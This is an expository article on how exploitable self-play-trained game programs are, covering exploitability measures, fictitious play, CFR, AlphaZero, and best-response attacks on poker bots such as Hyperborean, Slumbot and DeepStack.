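# Exploitable weaknesses in superhuman game-playing AI trained by self-play

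## What self-play training promises and how exploitability is measured

In self-play, a game-playing program learns from games against current or past copies of itself. Arthur Samuel used a form of it for checkers in the 1950s, and since the mid-2010s it has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, poker and other games. The program needs no human games to imitate and always has an opponent of its own strength. That opponent also takes advantage of the program's mistakes, so there is some reason to expect the program to become hard to exploit as well as strong. Yet several of these programs reliably lose to opponents built solely to beat them. Whether self-play removes weaknesses depends on what counts as a weakness, and game theory has an exact measure for that.

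### The value of a game and the price of a mistake

Most of the games in which self-play has had its best-known successes are two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that sets the probability of every move in every situation the player could face. Each two-player zero-sum game has a minimax value, the most that a player can guarantee on average however well the opponent plays. In rock-paper-scissors, the value is zero for both players. In a game that favours whoever moves first, it is positive for the first player and equally negative for the second.

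A best response is the strategy that scores highest against one fixed opponent strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, so each is a best response to the other. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game against every opponent, even one who knows the strategy in advance. It need not win as much as possible: against a weak opponent it can pass up most of the winnings on offer, which is the problem that Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, set out to solve. They write the exploitability of a single strategy $\sigma_i$, played by player $i$, as

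$$\mathrm{expl}(\sigma_i) = \max_{\sigma_{-i}} u_{-i}(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}) - v^*_{-i}$$

Here $u_{-i}$ is the opponent's average payoff and $v^*_{-i}$ is the value of the game to the opponent. Exploitability is the average payoff of a best-responding opponent minus the payoff that opponent could guarantee against any strategy. It is never negative, and it is zero for equilibrium play.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, suppose a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and a player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, gaining an average of 0.25 a round. Always playing rock would only break even, and always playing scissors would lose an average of 0.25. Paper is therefore the best response, and since the value of the game is zero, the player's exploitability is 0.25.

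Suppose two more players join, one who always plays rock and one who chooses each move at random with equal probability. The first has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. The second has an exploitability of 0, because no opponent can beat it on average. But in a tournament among the three players, every pairing would be even on average, so a rating computed from the results would rank them equal. The rating misses the difference because match results depend on who is in the tournament, while exploitability is measured against the strongest possible opponent.

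### Figures that do not always compare

Researchers define exploitability differently. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, measure a pair of strategies, one for each seat, by the average winnings of a best-responding opponent that plays half its games in each seat. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) follows the same averaging convention. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, use "NashConv" for the sum of both players' shortfalls and "exploitability" for that sum divided by the number of players. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the undivided sum.

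If both seats use the 50-25-25 mix, the single-strategy figure and the average are both 0.25, and the sum is 0.5. If one seat uses that mix and the other the even one, the average drops to 0.125 and does not show which strategy is weak. However, the average can be computed without knowing the value of the game, because the two seats' game values are equal and opposite and so cancel. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reproduced earlier results, had to reconcile papers that reported different measures, some of them in thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet in poker) per hand. Two published poker figures may differ by a factor of two only because they use different measures.

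The larger difficulty is that an exact figure requires an exact best response, which can only be found by working through the entire game. Timbers and colleagues put two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, at about $10^{14}$ decision points, which made the calculation barely feasible. No-limit hold'em has around $10^{160}$ and Go around $10^{170}$, far too many for an exact calculation. For such games, researchers build or train a particular attacker and measure how much it wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, so the true worst case is at least that bad. If the attacker fails to win, that is little evidence that a different attacker would fail too.

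Exploitability also fails to distinguish well between programs in chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable, since a best response beats both every time. They propose also measuring how much training an attacker needs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, likewise judge an attack by both its win rate and the computation it took. For Go, the amount of computation is the most informative measure, because nobody doubts that a perfect player would beat every existing program, and the important question is how little computation it takes to train a far from perfect player that can do so.

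### What a copy can and cannot correct

In theory, self-play removes a program's weaknesses by pitting it against a copy that may exploit them. Suppose a Go program tends to leave a certain kind of group undefended. If its copy can capture such groups, the program loses those games, and training makes the moves that led there less likely. The next copy is stronger and punishes subtler mistakes. Wang and colleagues grant that self-play will tend to have already found the easily discovered exploits and protected the program against them. They also cite as a reason for hope the mathematical result that idealized versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit.

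The conditions on that proof matter. In the plainest form of self-play, each new strategy is a best response to the latest one. In rock-paper-scissors, this training moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each strategy beats its predecessor in every round, so training appears to make perfect progress, but the current strategy's exploitability stays at 1 however long training runs. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes plain self-play as effective in transitive games, where beating a player means also beating everyone that player beats, and as liable to cycle in non-transitive ones. Learning in small steps does not necessarily help. Rudolph and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods, which gradually shift a program towards moves that scored well, can represent a mixed strategy but in general cycle, diverge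 or behave chaotically instead of settling on an equilibrium.

Fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, fixes this by computing each best response against the average of all earlier strategies. If the first strategy is again rock, the best response is paper, which makes the average half rock and half paper. Paper is also the best response to that average, which then becomes one third rock and two thirds paper. The exploitability of the average has now fallen from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3. Scissors is now as good a response as paper, and adding it next lowers the exploitability to 1/4. Over time, the exploitability is guaranteed to tend to zero, but only for the average, meaning a player who picks one of the past strategies at random before each game and follows it to the end. Each strategy added is still a constant move with an exploitability of 1.

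Two other procedures have convergence proofs that apply to a mix of past strategies. Double oracle keeps a pool of past strategies, computes the equilibrium among them, and adds a best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the pool starts with rock, then adds paper and scissors, and the equilibrium over the full pool is the even mix. For counterfactual regret minimization, the method behind the strongest poker programs, the guarantee applies to the average strategy, not the latest one. Fictitious play and double oracle take a lot of computation in large games because each best response requires its own training run.

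A newer group of methods aims at a usable final strategy by regularization, a penalty that holds the program back from committing too hard to its current favourite moves. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next strategy by the rule

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}[q(A)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

The first term rewards moves $A$ of high estimated value $q(A)$. The second penalizes distance from a fixed reference strategy $\rho$, for example uniformly random play, and the third penalizes a large change from the current strategy $\pi_t$. KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ set the strength of the penalties. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved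 that self-play with a policy-gradient method can approach an equilibrium of this kind. Their guarantee covers the best strategy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, and the equilibrium is of the regularized game.

It is now less clear how much this matters in practice. Rudolph and colleagues compared the main families of algorithms in over 7,000 training runs on five games, including variants of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which the opponent's moves are hidden. These games have millions of distinguishable situations but are small enough for exploitability to be computed exactly. The methods derived from fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimization failed to outperform ordinary policy-gradient methods with well-chosen settings. So simple self-play can reach low exploitability with enough enforced randomness, although this evidence comes from games in which a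 computer can check every reply.

### The AlphaZero recipe

The Go and chess programs that attackers have studied most closely descend from AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero as one method for chess, shogi and Go. It starts from the rules and random play. Its neural network takes a board position $s$ and returns two outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and the value head estimates how the game will end as a number $v$ between −1 and 1.

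Before each move, the program runs a tree search, a series of imagined continuations from the current position, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. Each continuation follows moves that the policy head rates as likely, that have led to good values so far, or that the search has seldom tried. When a continuation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average value of each move that led there. The number of positions examined before each move, called the number of visits, is the usual measure of how much such a program searches. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and chose each move with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it.

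The same network plays both sides to the end of the game, which yields a result $z$ of −1, 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the policy head's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the search's distribution over moves, and the third keeps the parameters small. Search usually finds better moves than the raw policy, so the policy improves by imitating it. The improved policy then guides a better search. The updated network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. Training for Go took 21 million games. The finished program beat an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, its predecessor, by 60 games to 40. In chess, it played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion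 program at the time, and lost none.

Those results have the usual limits of match results. AlphaZero plays against its latest self and keeps no average over its past strategies, so the proofs for fictitious play and related methods do not apply to it. This would be a fatal defect in poker. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, state that this type of search excels in games where both players see everything but cannot minimize exploitability in games with hidden information. Nothing is hidden in Go and chess, so some strategy without any randomness is unexploitable, and a program need not learn to mix its moves as a rock-paper-scissors player must. The program still has to find that strategy, though, and its training could get caught in cycles along the way.

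### Do strong players stop going in circles?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, offered a reason why this might rarely happen. They claim that the games people enjoy have a common shape. Among weak and middling players, many styles beat one another in cycles, but this non-transitivity shrinks as skill rises, until at the top the better player simply wins. Plotted with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, such a game looks like a spinning top. If the claim holds, a program that starts at a fairly high skill level, for instance because it has a good search, should need little protection against cycles. In a fully transitive game, training against a single current opponent is enough for steady progress.

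Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the wide middle exists. In their construction, Go players use their first moves, each on their own half of the board, to signal an identity number. Both then consult a fixed table of who is supposed to beat whom, and the designated loser resigns. Go leaves room for about 1,000 bits of signalling, so some cycle of strategies is at least $2^{1000}$ long. All the strategies in it are poor, and Czarnecki and colleagues state that the proof does not establish the narrow top, for which they relied on sampling. In most of their nine games, they collected about 1,000 agents by running standard search programs at different depths, including some that tried to lose, and played them against each other. They then found the equilibrium mix among all the agents, set its members aside as the first cluster, and repeated the step on the remaining agents. Large clusters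 indicate heavy cycling, and the clusters were largest in the middle of the skill range. The experiment used a 3×3 board for Go.

Records of human games show the same pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) analysed over one billion online chess games and found that non-transitivity peaked at ratings of roughly 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and declined at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar result in more than 10,000 game records of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

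These data don't sample the kind of opponent that matters for exploitability. Apart from the agents that play to lose, nearly all the players in them are trying to play well, whereas the maximum in the definition is taken over all strategies, including absurd ones that beat only one victim. The spinning top could be as narrow as claimed among good players, and a very weak player near the bottom could still beat the champion. Czarnecki and colleagues partly anticipated this when they argued that non-transitivity may trouble learning algorithms more than humans, because an algorithm asked only to beat certain opponents may find a weak strategy that does so. Wang and colleagues later gave an example in Go, an attacker that loses to most amateurs but beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals.

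Such gaps can survive because self-play reaches so few of the possible positions. Even at 400 moves a game, and counting each of the 800 simulations per move as a new position, AlphaZero's 21 million Go games cover fewer than $10^{13}$ positions out of some $10^{172}$. The network has to extrapolate to the rest. Self-play corrects a bad extrapolation only if one of the copies reaches such a position and profits from the error. But both copies share the same network, so if the value head underestimates the danger to one side, it also underestimates the opportunity for the other, and the copy that could profit has no particular reason to steer towards the position. AlphaZero adds random noise to its choices at the start of each search so that it tries unpromising moves, but a weakness can easily stay hidden if exposing it takes a long series of such moves.

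### Losing to a best response and contradicting oneself

Losing value to a best response and having conflicting evaluations are separate faults, and a program can have either without the other. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, assuming that opponents mix evenly. On that assumption all three moves are worth exactly zero, so the player's evaluations agree with one another and with the choice of rock, but an opponent who always plays paper still wins every round. Similarly, a value head that perfectly predicted the results of games between copies of a program would be consistent with everything it was trained on, but could be wrong about a different opponent. Conversely, a program might rate a Go position at 0.3 and its mirror image at 0.1, which is a contradiction because the rules treat the two alike. If it chooses a sound move in both, no opponent gains anything.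 AlphaGo Zero's designers knew about such inconsistencies, and the program rotated or reflected the board at random before each evaluation so that the network's different biases would average out. Silver and colleagues make a related point about tree search, which averages over many evaluations, so that their errors tend to cancel. Averaging helps much less when the errors are all in the same direction, as they may be across a family of positions that the network misreads. An opponent who can reach such positions at will and win from them has found exploitable incoherence, meaning evaluations or choices that conflict with one another in a way that yields reliable gains. A lost game alone does not show whether such incoherence was the cause, and finding out requires comparing what the program's evaluations imply before and after the mistake.

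## Poker programs that won matches and remained exploitable

Researchers have measured exploitability more thoroughly in poker than in Go or chess, and the measurements are often inconsistent with match results. Most of them are for heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and five public cards then appear in three stages, first three together and then one at a time. There are four rounds of betting, one before the first public cards and one after each stage. On each turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. The rules fix the size of every bet in limit hold'em, while no-limit hold'em allows any bet up to a player's whole stack of chips.

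### Learning from regret

Most of the strongest hold'em programs use counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes as repeated self-play between two algorithms that minimize regret. Regret is the amount a player has lost by not using the single strategy that would have been best in hindsight. Tracking a separate regret for every complete strategy is infeasible even in tiny games. Leduc hold'em, a research game with a six-card deck, has only 288 decision points but more than $10^{86}$ deterministic strategies. CFR instead keeps one running total for each action at each decision point, and these totals together put an upper bound on the regret for any complete strategy.

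A decision point, or information set, is defined by what the player knows: the private cards, the public cards and the betting so far. It covers every hand the opponent might hold. On each pass through the game, CFR calculates what each action at an information set $I$ would earn if both players otherwise kept to their current strategies. These amounts, called counterfactual values, are weighted by how likely the cards and the opponent are to bring the game to $I$, assuming that the player is trying to get there. Otherwise, a decision point that the current strategy avoids would carry almost no weight, and the algorithm would hardly ever correct the player's strategy there.

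The regret for an action $a$ on one pass is its value minus the value of the player's current mix of actions at that point. CFR adds this to the running total $R^T(a \mid I)$ and then chooses each action in proportion to its positive total:

$$\sigma^{T+1}(a \mid I) = \frac{\max(R^T(a \mid I),\, 0)}{\sum_{a'} \max(R^T(a' \mid I),\, 0)}$$

If no total is positive, every action gets the same probability.

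Suppose a player with a middling hand faces a bet. Against the opponent's current strategy, folding is worth 0 big blinds, calling 2 and raising −1. A player who picks each action a third of the time averages 1/3. The regrets are then −1/3 for folding, 5/3 for calling and −4/3 for raising, so the player's next strategy is to always call. But the opponent is learning too, and starts betting with hands that would win at a showdown but that it would fold to a raise. Calling is now worth −1 and raising 1. Folding would have been better than calling by 1 and raising by 2, so the total regrets become 2/3 for folding, 5/3 for calling and 2/3 for raising. The player's third strategy is therefore to fold with probability 2/9, call with probability 5/9 and raise with probability 2/9.

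In its last step, CFR averages these strategies and returns the result. It weights each strategy by how likely the player was to reach the decision while using it. If that likelihood was the same for all three strategies in the example, the average calls with probability 17/27 and folds and raises with probability 5/27 each. In two-player zero-sum games, this average converges to an equilibrium. Convergence can be slow, since halving the permitted error takes up to four times as many passes.

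### Solving a smaller game

CFR must store totals for the entire game, and for a long time no version of hold'em fitted into a computer's memory. Developers therefore shrank the game first. Card abstraction groups hands of similar strength and similar chances of improving, and the program plays every hand in a group the same way. Betting abstraction allows only a few bet sizes, usually fractions of the pot. CFR then finds a near-equilibrium of the smaller game. During a match, the program looks up the abstract situation most like the real one and plays the action stored there. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that this procedure reduces the $10^{160}$ situations of no-limit hold'em to about $10^{14}$.

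The convergence guarantee applies to the small game, but an opponent in the real game can use any distinction that the abstraction removed. Suppose the program knows only half-pot and full-pot bets and rounds a bet of 70% of the pot down to half. A player who calls a half-pot bet pays half a pot for a chance to win one and a half, and so needs to win 25% of the time to break even. Against the real bet, the player needs to win about 29% of the time. The program will therefore call with hands that win 27% of the time and lose money on them on average. Its choices are consistent within the abstract game, but in the real game it calls a larger bet using the odds for a half-pot bet. An opponent who knows where the rounding changes can exploit this repeatedly, so it is a fairly clear example of exploitable incoherence.

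Card abstraction creates a different weakness, because the program plays every hand in a group the same way. If a group contains hands that win 45% and 55% of the time against some bet, the program must call with both equally often. An opponent who doesn't group hands can bet in the situations where the group's average win rate is most misleading. Experiments on toy games had shown that finer groups can make a strategy more exploitable, but nobody knew whether that happened in real poker.

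### Limit hold'em, where the worst case is known

The answer required computing an exact best response in a game that people actually play. Limit hold'em has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states, and a plain calculation that visited three billion of them a second would take ten years. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made the calculation practical mainly by changing the order of the work. Because a player cannot see the attacker's cards, those cards don't affect the player's chance of reaching a given point with a given hand. The algorithm therefore goes through the publicly visible situations and handles all of the attacker's possible hands in each one together, looking up the player's strategy once instead of up to 1,326 times. They estimated that this alone may have made the calculation 110 times faster. Sorting the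 hands by strength made the comparison at a showdown 7.7 times faster. The algorithm also treats equivalent suits as one and divides the work among many processors.

Johanson and colleagues used it on more than three dozen strategies, which took ten processor-years in total. In practice, finer abstractions generally gave strategies closer to equilibrium, so the problem seen in the toy games was not typical. But programs that lost less in the worst case did not always do better in tournaments.

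Polaris, a program built around methods of the CFR family, lost to professionals at limit hold'em in 2007 and beat a team of them in 2008, yet its exploitability turned out to be roughly a quarter of a bet per hand. Professionals regard 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand (50 mbb/g) as a sizable margin, and a perfect opponent would have beaten Polaris by several times that. The professionals who lost to it could not find such an opponent's strategy in the hands they played.

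Cepheus, which Bowling and colleagues announced in 2015, closed almost all of this gap. They solved limit hold'em without abstraction. Even after they removed equivalent situations, the game had $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets, over 300 times as many as the largest simplified version solved before. The totals and strategies would have filled 262 terabytes, so they stored them as whole numbers and compressed them to less than 11 terabytes. They kept the data on the disks of 200 computers, each of which worked on its own parts of the game.

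They also used a faster variant, CFR+, which resets every negative running total to zero after each pass. In the example above, raising would have started the second pass at 0 instead of −4/3 and ended it at 2 instead of 2/3. An action that did badly at first can therefore return as soon as it starts to do well. With CFR+ the current strategies converged without averaging, so Bowling and colleagues used them as the solution. The computation took 68 days and about 900 processor-years, and the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/g.

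Bowling and colleagues chose 1 mbb/g as the threshold for calling the game essentially solved, and their reasoning is easy to check. Imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That makes about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and the margin that separates skill from luck at 95% confidence is

$$\frac{1.64 \times 5}{\sqrt{200 \times 12 \times 365 \times 70}} \approx 0.00105 \text{ big blinds per hand}$$

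or about 1 mbb/g. Even a perfect opponent who won at that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of being behind after a lifetime of play.

Cepheus is the best evidence that self-play can remove exploitable weaknesses from a program's play in a game that people play competitively. It had two advantages that were unavailable in no-limit hold'em. First, it stored separate totals for each information set, so it never had to generalise from one situation to another. Second, Bowling and colleagues could measure its remaining exploitability with the exact best-response calculation that Johanson and colleagues had developed.

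### A cheap attacker for no-limit hold'em

The Annual Computer Poker Competition had compared no-limit programs only by playing them against one another. The top three in 2016 finished very close together. Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8 won. Slumbot lost to it by 12 mbb/g, and Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 mbb/g. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a program called local best response (LBR) to test how such programs would do against an opponent that looked for their mistakes.

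LBR has access to the victim's strategy but not its cards. At the start of a hand, it assigns equal probability to every pair of private cards that includes none of LBR's own. Whenever the victim acts, LBR applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each pair by the probability that the victim would have acted that way with it, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If strong and weak hands are equally likely, and the victim raises with 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, a raise makes a strong hand four times as likely as a weak one.

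LBR then compares its own options one action ahead. It calculates as though both players would only check or call after that action, so the hand would go to a showdown unless the victim folded at once. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the number of chips needed to call, and $w$ the probability of winning a showdown against the victim's possible hands. Relative to folding, the value of calling is

$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

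For a raise of $b$, let $f$ be the probability that the victim folds and $w'$ the probability of winning against the hands that do not fold. Then

$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\big]$$

Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call, and LBR wins 55% of showdowns. Checking is worth 5.5 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the victim fold 40% of the time, and LBR beats the remaining hands 45% of the time, the bet is worth $4 + 0.6 \times (9 - 5.5) = 6.1$, so LBR bets, even though it would lose more often than it wins when the victim calls.

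This is a crude way to play poker, since LBR's calculations never include a second bet. But every action it takes is legal, so its average winnings cannot exceed those of a true best response and are therefore a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. LBR also uses its exact cards and the exact pot size, which gives it its advantage over programs that use abstraction.

Lisý and Bowling first tested local best response (LBR) on a player that always calls, for which the best strategy is known. It is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything if a win is more likely than not. This means betting on half of the hands and winning three quarters of those bets, for an average gain of a quarter of the stack. With stacks of 200 big blinds, that is 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 when it was free to bet from the start, because it put all its chips in as soon as its chance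 of winning passed 50%, and later cards sometimes favored its opponent. When Lisý and Bowling made it check and call through the first two rounds, it won 49.

### Worse than folding every hand

A player who folds every hand is a useful baseline for no-limit play. The players alternate between posting the big blind (1,000 mbb) and the small blind (500 mbb), so folding every hand loses an average of 750 mbb/g. No opponent can win more than that from this player, so 750 mbb/g is also the player's exploitability.

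Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs: the 2013 and 2014 versions of Hyperborean, from the University of Alberta, and the 2016 versions of Slumbot and Act1. All four used strategies computed by running a form of CFR on an abstract game. LBR won more than 3,000 mbb/g from each program, over four times what the program would have lost by folding every hand, and as much as 5,062 mbb/g, or about five big blinds per hand, from Hyperborean 2013. The competition winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not tested, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its developers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk space limit.

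Losses this large are hard to reconcile with the programs' match records unless other players never found these lines of play. The best three programs of 2016 differed by less than 24 mbb/g in their matches. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1, yet LBR, in its best settings, won about 700 mbb/g more from Slumbot than from Act1. Human experts had found only some of the weakness in programs of this type. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, another program that relied on abstraction, by 91 mbb/g, which observers called a huge margin.

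Card abstraction caused most of the losses to LBR. Lisý and Bowling restricted LBR to bets in Hyperborean 2014's own abstract game, so that no bet needed rounding, and LBR still won 4,789 mbb/g. They also tested a very large program that distinguished every hand but used only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. With LBR limited to the same four actions and both players' stacks reduced to 100 big blinds, LBR lost 536 mbb/g. Given 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403. A softer form of rounding, in which the program picks at random between the nearest bets in its abstract game, reduced this only to about 1,981.

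An attack as simple as LBR can also badly underestimate how exploitable a program is. When LBR could choose among all 56 bets from the first round onwards, it won just 574 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, less than it would have won from a player who folded every hand. It bet before it had learned much about its opponent's cards, which made the opponent fold in pots that would have grown. When LBR only checked and called for the first two rounds, then chose among the same 56 bets, it won 4,675 mbb/g.

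### DeepStack and the limits of a failed attack

DeepStack, which Moravčík and colleagues published in 2017, does not use a stored strategy, so it does not need to round the opponent's bets. Each time it acts, it runs CFR on the part of the game that lies ahead. Between decisions, it keeps the probability that it would hold each hand given its own play so far, and an upper limit on what the opponent could have expected to earn with each hand. From these, it can compute a strategy for the remaining play that is consistent with its earlier decisions, so it does not create new weaknesses by changing its plan midway.

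In the early rounds, running CFR to the end of the hand would still take too long, so DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate the value of every hand at that point. Moravčík and colleagues proved that exploitability stays below $k_1\epsilon + k_2/\sqrt{T}$, where $\epsilon$ is the error of the estimates, $T$ is the number of CFR passes, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants of the game. The proof assumes that the search considers every legal bet. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, so the guarantee does not cover the program that actually played.

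Moravčík and colleagues trained DeepStack's networks on randomly generated situations rather than on games the program had played. They generated ten million situations from after the fourth public card and one million from after the third, and solved each approximately with CFR. They chose the random hand probabilities to cover the situations CFR might encounter during its calculations, including those that good players would not reach. Random situations can also leave gaps, but unlike AlphaZero's training, DeepStack's did not depend on which positions came up in self-play.

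In late 2016 the International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack. DeepStack won by 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g) over 44,852 hands, or 486 after a correction for luck. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Two of the eleven lost about 1,000 mbb/g, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. The match is good evidence of DeepStack's strength, but 3,000 hands gave each player little chance to find a rare mistake, even with four weeks to play them.

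LBR was a more systematic test. The table gives the winnings Moravčík and colleagues report for it, in mbb/g, with losses as negative numbers. Outside the rounds named in each column, LBR only checked, called or, in some settings, folded.

| Program | Fold or call only | Pot-sized and all-in bets in rounds 3 and 4 | 56 bets in rounds 3 and 4 | 56 bets in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 | 983 |
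| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 | 1,227 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 | 847 |
| Always fold | 250 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Every hand distinguished, four actions | −424 | −536 | 2,403 | 1,008 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 | −602 |

LBR lost to DeepStack in every setting. The last column is the most relevant to the neural networks, because DeepStack relies on them most in the second round, and LBR lost 602 mbb/g there. DeepStack therefore did not make the particular mistakes that made the older programs exploitable, or at least an attacker that looks one action ahead could not exploit them.

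The row above DeepStack's shows why this is not proof. In the first two settings, the program that distinguished every hand looked just as safe. Lisý and Bowling knew that it was not, because with only four actions they could compute a full best response, which won 90 mbb/g in the same setting where LBR lost 536. With more bets to choose from, LBR then beat the program by 2,403 mbb/g. A negative lower bound is uninformative because exploitability is never below zero. Moravčík and colleagues say that DeepStack's flaws, if it has any, would take a more sophisticated search to find. They list its exploitability by LBR as zero, with a note that LBR found no positive bound, but readers can easily mistake that zero for a measurement of the worst case.

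### Libratus and repairs between sessions

Libratus, which Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown developed at Carnegie Mellon, faced stronger human opponents. From 11 to 30 January 2017, it beat four professionals who specialized in heads-up hold'em. It used an abstraction for the early part of each hand and computed a new solution for the later part during play, much as DeepStack did. Its early play could therefore contain the same kind of rounding errors as the competition programs, and professionals who play thousands of hands against one program have the time and motive to look for them.

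The developers had planned for this by making the stored strategy, or blueprint, extensible. Like attackers, the professionals exposed gaps by using bet sizes that the blueprint lacked, and the program's computers worked out proper replies overnight. By the next session, the blueprint might already include a reply to a bet that had exposed a gap.

Such repairs are efficient because they address the bets that opponents are using, and nobody could have computed replies to every bet in advance. But the overnight repairs were based on what four professionals tried over three weeks, so they offered no protection against a bet that none of the four thought of. The match result does not show how exploitable Libratus was at the end, just as the 2008 victory did not show how exploitable Polaris was. Developers of Go programs later used the same cycle of attack and repair, with trained programs as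 the attackers instead of professionals.

### Poker without CFR

All the programs discussed so far approach equilibrium by solving the full game, an abstract version of it or the part still to be played. Polaris, Cepheus and the competition programs learned by CFR-style self-play. DeepStack and Libratus also used it, although DeepStack adds neural networks. None of these programs learned from the results of whole games against itself, as AlphaZero did.

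In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) built a poker agent whose network takes in the cards and the betting history and returns an action directly, without any search. They trained it with a policy-gradient method in three days on eight graphics processors. They wrote that plain self-play tends to leave a poker agent stuck in a strategy that others can counter, so they had it play against a pool of its best earlier versions. With the same amount of data, this version reached a rating of 1597, compared with 1033 for an agent trained only against itself. These ratings come from matches, so they do not measure how exploitable the agent remains.

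In 100,000 hands against Slumbot, which had won the 2018 competition, the agent won 111 mbb/g. A re-creation of DeepStack won 103, and a program that ran CFR on a coarser abstraction than Slumbot's lost 20. Li and colleagues also entered a program made entirely of rules written by skilled players in their group, without self-play, and it beat Slumbot by 57. They attributed this to the known exploitability of programs that rely on abstraction. Because the hand-written program was not built to beat Slumbot in particular, its win is stronger evidence that competition results had guaranteed little.

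LBR lost to the self-play agent by more than 335 mbb/g over 40,000 hands. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the agent flawless, but they take it as a sign of low exploitability. This is the same kind of evidence as for DeepStack and has the same weakness, but here no theorem about the training method supports it. The result supports the claim that neural self-play with a pool of past opponents produced a no-limit player that does not make the gross errors of the 2016 programs, but it does not show how much a better attacker would win.

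The OpenHoldem paper also describes such an attacker. It freezes the victim and treats it as part of the environment, which makes finding a best response an ordinary single-agent learning problem. Over many hands, the attacker learns which actions win money and can discover plans that span several rounds. Unlike LBR, it does not need to know the probabilities behind the victim's actions. Its average winnings in later matches give a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Li and colleagues propose the method as a standard test, and it is the test most like the later attacks on Go programs, but their exploitability analysis of the self-play agent relies on LBR and includes no figure from this method.

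More recent work aims to win more from weak opponents. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) adds a memory of earlier hands to AlphaHoldem, a program with the same kind of two-part network and pool of past versions as OpenHoldem's agent. The new agent trained against deliberately flawed players as well as its own past versions. The experiments used Leduc hold'em and the even smaller Kuhn poker, where a computer can find exact best responses, so they don't directly measure the exploitability of a full no-limit program. In Leduc hold'em, the new agent won about 1 big blind per hand from the flawed players it had trained against, twice as much as an agent that had learned to play soundly by training only against its past versions.

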